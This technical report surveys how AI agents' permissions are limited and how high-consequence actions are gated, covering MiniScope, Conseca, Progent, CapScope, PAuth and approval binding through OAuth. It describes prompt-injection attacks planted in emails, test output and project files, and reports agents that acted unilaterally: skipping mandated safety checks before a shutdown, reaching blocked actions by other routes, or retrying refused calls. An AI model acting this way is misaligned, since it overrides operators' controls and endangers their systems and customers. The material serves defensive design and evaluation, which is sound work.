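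- Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one.

The team moved the controls out of the agent's reach. Tools and model-written code now run in a small virtual machine, separate from the program that sets policy and obtains credentials. A barrier outside that machine allows only approved outgoing connections, so the screenshot can no longer be sent out.

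Tools inside the machine receive a placeholder instead of a credential. When the agent saves code to GitHub, a proxy outside the machine checks that the placeholder belongs to that tool call, destination and operation, then adds a real, short-lived credential to the outgoing request. Each placeholder works once, so a copy is useless later. Microsoft's security documentation is less consistent. It describes a token passed to the tool's process but also states that tool code never handles tokens. The team is also testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them, which would cover the customer's credential.

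Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes an agent whose identity starts with no rights over a customer's systems. An administrator assigns it groups of resources and chooses between a read-only level and a "Privileged" level that can also make changes. If a read-only agent has to restart a service, it can ask an administrator for approval, and the operation runs once with the administrator's permissions. This elevation is temporary but not minimal, because the administrator may have many more rights than a restart needs. Its safety therefore depends on the approval covering only that operation.

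Microsoft reports that an incident or a failed deployment can now start an investigation with nobody present. The drawback is that every change waits for a person, whether it affects a disposable test machine or a critical service, and the agent can't delete anything. The team is building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and would let low-risk changes through. The product documentation already describes an autonomous mode that uses the agent's own identity without asking for approval, so customers may be running the agent under looser rules than the article describes.

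The article gives no failure rates from before and after the redesign, so it is hard to judge how much safer the agent has become. It describes gaps that the team found and closed. One let the agent perform a blocked action through a different execution route. Another let an outside tool server expand what its tools did after the team had approved the server. The sub-agent level also looks weak, because sub-agents share their parent's identity (msandbu, 2026, *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*).

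Least privilege would have done little to stop the agent from shutting down the virtual machine. The agent needed permission to shut down machines because that was part of its job, but it used that permission without enough evidence. Preventing this requires a check on the particular action.

### How rights creep upward

An agent tends to gain rights and seldom loses any. Missing rights cause "access denied" errors and complaints, but an agent with too many rights works fine, so nobody has a reason to check them. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a read-only role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team adds a broader role than the new work requires and doesn't revisit it.

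In March, Acme's refund issuer might be unable to look up a delivery date, so an administrator lets it read all shipping records. In June it can't correct a misspelled name, so it gets the record editor's role, which also lets it change customers' bank details. Both decisions seem reasonable at the time. But a malicious ticket can now cause the agent to replace a customer's bank details with a thief's and then issue a refund to that account.

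Unused permissions are common in ordinary computing too. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed.

A review can catch much of this by comparing the rights an agent holds with the rights recorded in its logs. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using this comparison both to remove and to add rights. If the agent hasn't used a baseline right during the review period, the system proposes removing it. If the agent keeps borrowing the same right, the system proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. Frequent use shows that the agent needs the right, but holding it permanently may still be unsafe.

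Usage logs can make a needed right look unnecessary and an abused right look necessary. A right that the agent needs only for the year-end accounts looks unused in July, while the right to change bank details looks necessary if the agent uses it every week, even if a thief is behind some of the changes. Reviewers should therefore also compare each right with the agent's stated purpose and check what the rights allow in combination. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever an agent's work changes materially, which at Acme would have meant a review in June. Temporary elevation would have left less to review, because the right to correct one customer's name would have expired the same day.

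## Systems that derive an agent's permissions from its task, and how they perform

Reviews and expiry dates remove rights that an agent no longer needs, but someone still has to decide what each new task requires. An assistant that takes requests in ordinary language may start a new kind of task every few minutes. In its February concept paper, NIST asked how an organisation can set least privilege for an agent whose actions it can't fully predict at deployment.

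The proposed systems differ in where they get the *policy*, the list of calls an agent may make and the conditions on them. A person can write it, as Acme did with its $100 refund rule, a program can reconstruct it from the tools' documentation, or a language model can write it from the user's request. Some systems also revise the policy while the agent works, as the agent learns more about the task or as the evidence about the agent's safety changes.

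Hand-written policies suit an agent that does one job but are hard to write for a general assistant. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that a policy written for a single task is too narrow for any other, but loosening it to cover every task makes it too broad to block attacks.

### Permissions from the tools' documentation

Services such as Gmail and Slack already sort their functions into OAuth *scopes*, each of which lets an outside program call certain functions. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Berkeley and IBM, uses these scopes to work out the least access a task needs. It takes the list of calls the agent plans to make and looks up which scopes permit each one. It scores each scope by the number of functions it opens, then chooses the set with the lowest total score that covers the whole plan.

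Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for all the calls together. For example, if the narrowest scope for one call opens three functions and the narrowest for another opens four, the two scopes open seven in total, even when a single scope that opens five would cover both calls. Such overlaps are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 functions can be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

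The user then refuses the chosen scopes or approves them once, for the session, or permanently. A checker outside the agent compares every call with the approved scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call passes. If a legitimate step needs more scopes, the checker returns an error and the agent can revise its plan, which leads to a new request for approval.

Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with asking a language model to choose the scopes. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices gave access to 12 percent more functions than MiniScope's, and those of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, gave access to more than twice as many. They also used the calculation to identify six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed in late 2025. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could call 50 functions, although its advertised actions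 required only 32.

MiniScope doesn't restrict the arguments of a function call, so permission to send email covers every recipient. It also measures danger crudely, by counting functions, so it rates a scope with three functions, including deletion, as less dangerous than one with five that only read. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their optimum is unique. If two sets of scopes tie, the choice between them has to depend on something other than least privilege. An attacker may also have hijacked the agent that produces the plan, so MiniScope relies on the user to notice when a request to answer an email leads to a request for permission to delete it. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often attacks succeed against the system.

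### Permissions from the user's request

A language model can set conditions on a tool call's arguments as well, because it can infer from the request who should receive an email or which files matter. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that does this. Before the agent starts, a separate model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and the user's contacts. It writes a policy with a reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the rules.

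In one of their examples, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work email and answer anything urgent. In simplified form, the model's policy is:

```
send_email
  allowed:    yes
  sender:     contains "alice"
  recipient:  contains "@work.com"
  subject:    contains "urgent"

delete_email
  allowed:    no
```

This policy would block an instruction to delete Alice's inbox, but it is both too loose and too strict. It would accept an outside address such as `thief@work.com.example.net`, which contains the required text, and reject a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down", because the subject lacks the word "urgent".

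When Conseca refuses a call, it gives the agent the reason so it can try something else. After ten failures, the task ends unfinished. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the policy writer had good reason to allow it. One planted message is not enough to estimate how often attacks succeed.

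### Policies that change during the task

That exception shows the limit of a policy fixed at the start. If Alice asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in her inbox, nobody can tell which tools the agent will need until it opens the list. Progent therefore lets a model propose changes to the policy as results come in, and controls which changes take effect.

At first the agent may only search for the email containing the list. The list includes summarizing recent email and sending the summary to Alice on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting messages. An *SMT solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one refused. It would, so the change is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to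 that name. This only narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.

One of the recent emails might contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction misleads the model that writes the policy, letting the agent send email would expand its permissions, and the approver can refuse the expansion. Progent blocks the call, gives the agent the reason, and asks it to continue the user's task another way.

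Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It gives the agent ordinary tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data its tools return. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent reduced how often the agent carried out the attacker's task from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed the user's tasks about as often as before. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because the user's task requires permission to book hotels.

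On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Hand-written rules brought it to zero, which suggests that a person who understands the tools can write a better policy than the model did.

In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent rate therefore reflects how well the model wrote policies, since the solver's warnings had no effect. Even the initial policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. Refusing every expansion was safer than approving every one. Human review reduced successful attacks to zero, but this result assumes that the user would recognise and reject a malicious address.

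Fewer attacks succeed against newer models even without Progent, so it has fewer to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, attackers succeeded 6.8 percent of the time without Progent and 0.5 percent with it. For current models, the rate without Progent would probably be even lower.

### A ceiling for the task and a share for each agent

When several agents work on a task, a single policy for the whole task has another weakness: it gives every agent the permissions that any of them needs. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some login code, and one agent runs the tests while another edits the source files. A tampered test prints an official-looking note asking for a new signing key in one of those files, and the agent running the tests tries to add it. A shared policy has to allow the edit because the fix requires changing that file.

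CapScope, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built for coding agents, gives each agent only part of the task's permissions:

1. A model gets the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a ceiling for the whole task and freezes it before any agent opens a file.
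3. When an agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope drops any that exceed the ceiling.
4. Before each call, CapScope checks the permissions of the agent that made it.

The agent that runs the tests therefore gets no right to write files, and the new key never reaches the source code.

Bouras and colleagues ran five small Python repairs with Qwen3.5-Flash, an inexpensive model, in May 2026. They planted instructions in five places, such as a README file, a source comment and the test output, and ran each combination three times under each of four arrangements:

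| Arrangement | Attack took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary project operations that nobody had thought to forbid. Dividing the permissions between agents helped much more than fitting them to the task, without losing any more repairs.

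The three attacks that still succeeded against CapScope all came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than its subtask needs, and that planted text can influence how the lead agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent gets. In both cases, the ceiling limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

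In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the ceiling did not include permission to edit the faulty file. A deployed system could ask the developer to approve that one permission, but the evaluation ran without human approval. CapScope also depends on a separate sandbox, because running a project's tests executes code that an attacker may have changed.

### Authorising one exact call

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, which tries to permit only the exact calls that the user's request implies. Some of these calls depend on information that nobody has at the start. In the paper's example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000, a request that no fixed spending limit can express.

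The user signs the text of the request, and the agent sends it to both banks. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the calls the bank should expect. Chase expects one transfer to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance, only if the balance exceeds $1,000.

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed message that also records which call produced the figure. The agent attaches this message to its transfer request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates $300 and accepts a transfer of that amount to that recipient. If the agent requests $301 or names someone else, Chase asks the user about that payment. Chase would also have to accept each authorised payment only once, or a hijacked agent could repeat it.

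Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AgentDojo's tasks and a few new shopping tasks, mainly using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the request, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. The researchers wrote these calls themselves, so the result shows that the check works but not how often an attacker could get a real agent to make them. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. All 100 did after the researchers filled in missing details, such as the hour of a calendar reminder.

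### When a model writes its own limits

If a model writes the policy, a manipulated or vague request can produce a policy that is too broad, and the enforcement code will apply it as written. This is circular, because least privilege is supposed to protect against a model's mistakes but here depends on a model getting the policy right.

Conseca and CapScope address manipulation by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. This removes the easiest attack, since an email can't change a policy written by a model that never saw the email. But untrusted text can still reach the policy writer. Zhu and colleagues note that users may paste text from a web page into their requests. Conseca also trusts file names, and CapScope's policy writer receives them too, so anyone who can add a file to a project can put text in front of the policy writer by choosing the file's name.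 Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names.

Progent's policy writer has to read untrusted text when it updates a policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may cause these updates to relax the policy. The solver prevents an update from doing this unnoticed, but the objection still applies if Progent approves expanded permissions automatically.

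Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslated request will nearly always block a legitimate call instead of permitting a harmful one, since a wrong rule would have to match the attacker's amount and recipient by chance. This is convincing for an attack by a stranger but weaker for ordinary mistakes, because two models may well misread the same awkward sentence in the same way. If Chase's model and the agent's model both miss the condition about $1,000, Chase will accept a payment that the user didn't want.

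Vague requests are harder still, because isolating the policy writer doesn't help it determine what the user meant. "Sort out my inbox", for example, might or might not include deleting old messages. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that their policies are only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. PAuth sends vague requests back to the user, who then has to read a more precise version carefully before signing it.

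The best protection is a set of outer limits that no model writes. Progent supports permanent rules that a policy for a single task cannot override. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a model's reading of the task with a ceiling for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. In the effective-rights formula, the model then sets only the task grant. If someone asks Acme's refund issuer to "make this customer happy" and the model grants refunds of any size, the agent's ceiling still limits each refund to $100.

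### Authority that depends on evidence

Replacing an agent's model may also be a reason to reduce its rights, even for a task the agent has performed safely many times. Acme might let its refund issuer make refunds of up to $100 because it passed a set of prompt-injection tests, but those results no longer apply once Acme replaces the model.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, or ACCA, ties an agent's rights to this kind of evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that first discards any evidence that is invalid or doesn't apply to the agent's present state and surroundings. The remaining evidence supports certain claims, for example that the agent resists planted instructions in support tickets. A policy then converts the claims into rights, which can never exceed a ceiling that the agent's principal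 has set:

*applicable evidence → supported claims → current rights, up to the ceiling*

A system can reduce an agent's rights even when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari describes a trading agent that passed its tests under normal market conditions. When prices swing violently, those tests no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each order, or restrict the agent to making recommendations. It can restore the agent's rights based on new evidence.

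A numbered *epoch* keeps queued actions from running on outdated permissions. Suppose an agent gets permission for an order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit falls and the epoch advances to 42. The component that submits orders compares the order's epoch with the current one and rejects the order, which then needs a new permission decision. The comparison and submission must happen in a single step, or the epoch could change between them.

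Shajari tested the rules, including the rejection of outdated orders, in a simulated trading system. The tests show that the software can follow its own rules in one field, but not that the rules prevent harm. Someone also has to record which tests and assumptions each right depends on. If Acme forgot to record that its injection tests applied to one model, the $100 limit would stay in place after that model was replaced.

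### What a fair comparison would measure

These results don't show which system is best, because each team chose different tasks, models and attacks. A fair comparison would run every system on the same current models, against attackers who know how the defence works. Shi and colleagues tried such attacks on Progent, including planted text that told the model to update the policy, and found that only marginally more attacks succeeded. A fair comparison would also count harm that actually occurred, as Bouras and colleagues did by checking for changed files. It would report attacks that stay within the agent's permissions separately, since no team claims that its system stops them. Some of the attacks would consist of many small permitted calls, because Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on accumulated actions as one of the main remaining gaps.

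Evaluations need to count false denials separately, because a drop in completed tasks, such as Conseca's from 14.0 to 12.0, combines refusals with other failures. For example, three of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the run reached its time limit, even though the code already passed its tests.

The burden on users depends on how many questions they are asked and how hard those questions are to answer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. Only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates needed approval, but that is a share of updates, not requests, so it doesn't show that Progent asks less often. A specific question such as "May the agent send $301 to this account?" is easier to judge than a broad one such as "May the agent make transfers?"

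Permanent approval reduces the burden of approving requests, but the agent keeps its permissions after the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between making correct decisions on single calls and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. A comparison of systems should therefore include what the agent can still do after it finishes the task.

These systems slow agents by very different amounts. MiniScope's calculation added at most about 7 percent to running time, while having GPT-5 choose the scopes lengthened the longest jobs from roughly 5 seconds to 20. CapScope more than doubled the mean time of a repair, partly because the model kept retrying refused calls. The model repeated the attacker's action in 27 of the 34 runs where it attempted it. Evaluators should time attacked and ordinary runs separately, since most of a company's runs will be ordinary.

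A slower system may still be more practical if it fits what a company already has. MiniScope uses existing OAuth scopes. Progent can run as a proxy in front of an agent that the company can't modify, but it then doesn't cover tools built into the agent. CapScope needs an agent program that can block a call before it runs and keep separate permissions for each sub-agent. PAuth requires the most, because every service has to run a language model and see the user's request, or the company has to place a trusted proxy in front of the service. The model fees are 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task for each service.

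The audit record should show an investigator which policy applied to a call, where it came from and why the system allowed or refused the call. A written reason for each rule helps only if it matches the rule. In Conseca's email example, the stated reason was that recipients had to be on Alice's list of work contacts, but the rule accepted any address containing "@work.com". An investigator who read only the reason would wrongly conclude that the agent could email only people on that list.

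## How staged execution holds back a high-consequence action

An agent with only the permissions its task requires can still use one at the wrong time. Azure SRE Agent, for example, shut down a virtual machine before finishing its safety checks. Staged execution guards against this by making an action pass several gates before it takes effect.

### What the term covers

"Staged execution" is not a standard term, and researchers use similar words for different things. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, an add-on with much the same loop under other names: propose, trigger, check, then commit or revise. JevAct checks only selected proposals and sends a rejected one back to the model with feedback, up to a fixed number of times.

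*LEAP* (2026) uses "propose, verify, commit" to make agents faster. A draft model guesses the next few actions and tries them in a copy of the environment, then the main model confirms or corrects them. This verification only checks whether the main model would have chosen the same action, so it doesn't stop a harmful action that the main model would choose.

Splitting work into stages achieves little if the checks between them test the wrong thing. *Authoring for Living Worlds* (Cudlenco, 2026) uses "staged pipeline" for six writing steps that turn an idea into scenes for a simulated world. The pipeline produced 45 complete scripts from 50 attempts, but the simulator could run none of them. Each stage had checked the format of its output but not whether the simulated world could host the scene.

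Staged execution is also easy to confuse with a staged rollout, in which a company gives an agent more access and autonomy over weeks or months. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend such a rollout, which they call "progressive deployment". Even an agent that has completed its rollout may need a gate before a mass deletion.

In a *plan-then-execute* agent, a planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data, and an executor carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that this design resists prompt injection because an instruction hidden in a web page can't add a step to a finished plan. The hidden instruction can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to find a company report and email a summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls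 the report can get a phishing link into that email.

Each step of such a plan also takes effect as soon as the executor reaches it. The plan "find stale customer records and delete them" can destroy records that the company must keep by law, even if nobody has tampered with it. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore add a pause for human approval before irreversible actions.

A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach, so it is a good place for a dry run. But if the agent is allowed to contact the live customer database from inside the sandbox, a deletion in that database takes effect at once. *Cordon* (2026) sorts existing defences by when they determine whether an effect may become lasting: before planning, when the agent calls a tool, while the tool runs, before the result goes out, or afterwards. A sandbox works while the tool runs. Staged execution checks the same action at several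 of these points.

The simplest control similar to staged execution is a confirmation box, where someone clicks "Allow" and the agent continues. Kasselman and colleagues state that a click in the agent's own interface is not authorization. The click has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, because the service that carries out the action can't verify a click.

### The stages as a state machine

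A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move between them only along listed paths. For a high-consequence action, the paths could be:

```
proposed → validated → previewed → approved → committing ⇄ verifying → finished

↓

reversed
```

If a check fails before the commit, the request moves to a "rejected" state. If anyone changes the request, it goes back to "proposed". A request can't move directly from "proposed" to "committing", and a program outside the agent records the current state, so the agent can't skip ahead by reporting that it has already done the checks.

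| Stage | Input | Who controls it | How it can fail | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The task and what the agent has read | The agent | A mistake or planted text leads to a harmful request | A proposal changes nothing |
| Validate | The exact call and its arguments | Rules written by the operator | No rule covers the harm | Reject any call that no rule permits |
| Preview (dry run) | The call and the current data | The service that holds the data | The real run has effects that the preview lacked | Without a preview, don't ask for approval |
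| Approve | The call and its preview | A person or rule chosen by the operator | The approver misses a problem or never answers | Treat silence as refusal |
| Commit in small batches | The approved call | A separate program that holds the credential | The data has changed, or a reply gets lost | Stop before the next batch |
| Verify | The preview and the actual changes | A program the agent can't edit | It relies on the agent's own report | Treat an unexplained change as a failure |
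| Finish or reverse | The result of verification | The operator's recovery procedure | Some effects are permanent | Keep the request open and alert its owner |

Validation has to cover more than whether a call is well formed. *OperAItor* (2026), which concerns agents that help run chemical plants, points out that a command can name a real controller, stay within its permitted range and still push the plant towards an emergency shutdown. It compares five ways to validate a command:

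- checking only that the plant's software can execute it;
- asking a second language model to review it;
- trying it on a *digital twin*, a computer model of the plant;
- applying fixed rules;
- applying fixed rules and also projecting the consequences.

The plant's ordinary safety interlocks stay active whichever method the operator picks. Rejecting every command would stop the agent from doing harm, but also from helping the plant recover from a fault.

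The commit stage depends on who holds the credential. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, observe that before agents, the person who approved a software change usually held the credential needed to merge it into the main code. With an agent, a person may review the change while the agent's program holds the credential, so the merge can go ahead without the review. They propose a separate *commit adapter*, the only program with the credential, which acts only when there is a matching approval record. They warn that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. An agent with that access can bypass the adapter.

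Verification should compare the actual changes with the approved ones. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved database update that also leaves behind a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, runs the action inside a boundary it controls, collects the lasting changes and compares them with the approval before committing them. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect commit the researchers tried. It can't stop effects outside its boundary, such as an email that another company's server has already delivered.

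### Sorting actions into tiers

Most actions don't need all seven stages. According to AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, so agents should pause only where human judgment changes the outcome. The six agencies advise sorting actions by their potential impact, the likelihood of error and how easily someone could reverse them. For Acme, the result might look like this:

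| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Tier and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a support ticket | Low | Moderate | Easy | 1: runs at once and enters the log |
| Hide up to 20 customer records in one request | Low | Moderate | Restorable for 30 days | 2: rules and a dry run |
| Hide more than 20 customer records | High | Moderate | Restorable for 30 days | 3: also one person's approval and small batches |
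| Erase customer records permanently | High | Low | None | 4: also a second approver |
| Delete an audit log | High | Low | None | 4: also a second approver |

Acme shouldn't average the three factors. Permanent erasure belongs in the top tier even if the agent rarely makes mistakes, because a single mistake could not be undone. The tier depends on a call's arguments as well as the tool, since the same tool can hide one record or a thousand.

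The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. A hijacked agent could describe a mass deletion as routine cleanup, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may rate a dangerous step as safe. Ordinary code should therefore assign the tier based on the tool, its arguments and the preview. If the preview shows that a request to hide 15 customers would also remove 3,000 invoices, the code should move the request up a tier. The agent could reasonably be allowed to ask for a stricter tier, but never a looser one.

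The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving an automated checker a different prompt or model from the planner.

Tiers also need periodic review. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that security teams keep a table with one row per workflow, recording how much autonomy the agent has, who answers for it and when that autonomy expires. The expiry date forces a new decision, which is useful because the likelihood of error can change whenever the operator replaces the agent's model.

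### Deleting 1,200 customer records

Suppose Acme asks a records agent to clear out customers who haven't ordered anything or logged in for five years.

1. *Propose.* At 14:00 the agent asks to soft-delete 1,200 records. A *soft delete* hides a record but keeps its data, so Acme can restore it. The request lists the record numbers, because a search such as "inactive for five years" might match different records by the time it runs.
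2. *Validate.* The rules confirm that the agent may soft-delete customer records and that all 1,200 exist. They put the request in tier 3.
3. *Preview.* The customer database works out what the deletion would change, without changing anything. It finds that 38 of the records are under *legal hold*, which means Acme must keep them for a lawsuit or an investigation. The system rejects the request and returns the 38 numbers. The agent submits a new request for the other 1,162, which passes validation and a second dry run.
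4. *Approve.* At 14:06 Maria, who is responsible for customer records, looks at the number of records, the rule for choosing them, a sample and the 38 exclusions. She approves the request. Her approval lasts 15 minutes, until 14:21.
5. *Commit.* The commit program soft-deletes 10 records.
6. *Verify.* A checking program confirms that those 10 records have disappeared from view, that no others have changed, and that their invoices still open.
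7. *Finish or reverse.* The commit program works through the other 1,152 in twelve batches of up to 100, with the same check after each. If a check fails, it stops and restores the records it has hidden so far.

At 5 a second, the deletions take about four minutes, which leaves time for the checks before the approval expires. If the approval expired partway through, the remaining batches would need a new one.

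The dry run is needed even when the first batch is small, because it examines all the records and can find rare exceptions that the batch could miss. If the agent had started on the original 1,200 records and picked its first ten at random, the chance of including at least one under legal hold would have been only about 28 percent. A small first batch is good at exposing faults that affect every record, such as a deletion tool that also removes invoices.

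Agents often look for another route when a system refuses a call. After the rejection in step 3, the records agent could try to lift the legal holds on the 38 records and then delete them. Acme should make sure that the agent does not have permission to lift legal holds.

### Binding the approval to one action

Maria approved one particular deletion. To keep the agent from using her approval for anything else, the commit program makes four checks before it acts:

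- *The action is the same.* The system calculated a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the operation, the database and the list of 1,162 record numbers. If the agent swaps even one record for another, the digest no longer matches.
- *The approval is current.* After 14:21 the commit program refuses it.
- *The approval is unused.* The agent can't run the same job again next week.
- *The data hasn't changed.* Each record has a version number, which the program compares with the one in the preview. It also looks for new legal holds.

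The digest helps only if Maria saw the material it covers. Bindschaedler and colleagues require the review screen to show stored material that has its own digest and that the agent can't alter afterwards. If the agent wrote the summary on the screen, Maria might approve "1,162 inactive customers" while the digest covered 1,162 active ones.

Two requests can also have the same effect but different digests, for instance because they list the same records in a different order. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first converts each call to a standard form using rules specific to the tool, and rejects calls that remain ambiguous.

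The last check can be awkward. Suppose the legal department places a hold on one more customer at 14:07. The strict response is to return to the preview with a list of 1,161 and ask Maria again. Acme could instead specify in the original request that the program skips any record that has gained a hold. That seems safe here because it only makes the deletion smaller, but skipping one half of a transfer between two accounts would leave the books unbalanced. Either way, the database must check and hide each record in a single operation, or a hold could arrive after the check but before the record is hidden.

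Single-use tokens can still allow the same action to happen twice. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms a $500 transfer, the system issues a single-use token and the bank makes the payment, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent treats the transfer as failed and requests it again. If the system records only that the first token is spent, it may issue a second one for the same confirmation, and the bank then pays twice even though each token was used only once.

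CapLease keeps a permanent record of the user's confirmation instead of tracking tokens. It changes the confirmation's status from "issued" to "prepared" before the transfer and to "committed" afterwards. If a request is repeated, CapLease finds the existing record and sends the request to the bank with the same reference number, so the bank can return the earlier result without paying again. If the bank ignores reference numbers, CapLease can limit how often it submits the payment, but it can't guarantee that the money moves only once.

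Xu and colleagues ran agents built on three families of models through 10,152 simulated tasks in which outcomes were uncertain, for example because a reply was lost. The agents frequently repeated calls that might already have succeeded. Single-use tokens allowed duplicates, but CapLease and an ordinary server that kept the same records both prevented them. This indicates that the protection comes from the records, not from a special token.

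*Agenra* (2026) is stricter and treats an approval as used even when the tool fails. This prevents a second attempt on the same approval, but the approver then has to decide again after every network fault.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tie each approval to the version of the approval policy and the path the workflow took. If a workflow has one branch for test records and another for customer records, an approval given on the first doesn't count on the second. Their checker rejected artificial workflows with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a path around the gate. They reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases in code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that a company could keep such records, but they haven't compared the design with a live approval system.

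### Carrying the approval with OAuth

Acme can send much of this through existing standards. An ordinary OAuth scope such as `customers.delete` cannot include a list of records. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a field called `authorization_details` that can describe a specific action, such as paying a certain amount to a certain account.

A second standard brings in the approver. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, usually shortened to CIBA, let a program start a request on one device while a person signs in and consents on another. IBM offers a CIBA service that accepts `authorization_details` in the same request. Acme's request to the authorization server could contain:

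```
login_hint:        maria@acme.example
binding_message:   7K2Q
requested_expiry:  600
authorization_details:
  type:      customer_deletion
  actions:   soft_delete
  count:     1162
  digest:    b41f09...
```

The authorization server sends a notification to Maria's phone. The notification shows the code 7K2Q, which also appears on the screen where she reviewed the deletion, so she can tell that the notification is for that deletion. If she approves, the server issues an access token containing the deletion's details, and the commit program compares them with the deletion it is about to perform.

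The `requested_expiry` field limits how long the request can wait for Maria's answer, here ten minutes. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* uses 90 seconds in an example. The approval's 15-minute life is a separate limit, which has to come from the access token's expiry time.

Even with these standards, the commit program still has to enforce single use and check that the data hasn't changed. Kasselman and colleagues add that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task, because it only provides for requests that the client program initiates. Acme could have the commit program act as that client, so that it would start the request whenever a proposal reached the approval gate and the token would never pass through the agent.

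Acme and its software suppliers also have to agree beforehand on what a `customer_deletion` entry contains, because the standard has no way to publish such descriptions. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way to publish them. The draft would also let a service reply that a request lacks necessary details. A deletion service could then refuse a token without a digest and indicate what was missing.

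### SOTERIA and the order of steps

Approving the right action helps little if the agent can skip the dry run. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces the order of steps. The system starts from written rules, such as an airline's rule that an agent must check whether a passenger has already flown before it cancels the booking. A language model translates the rules into logical formulas, and people check the result.

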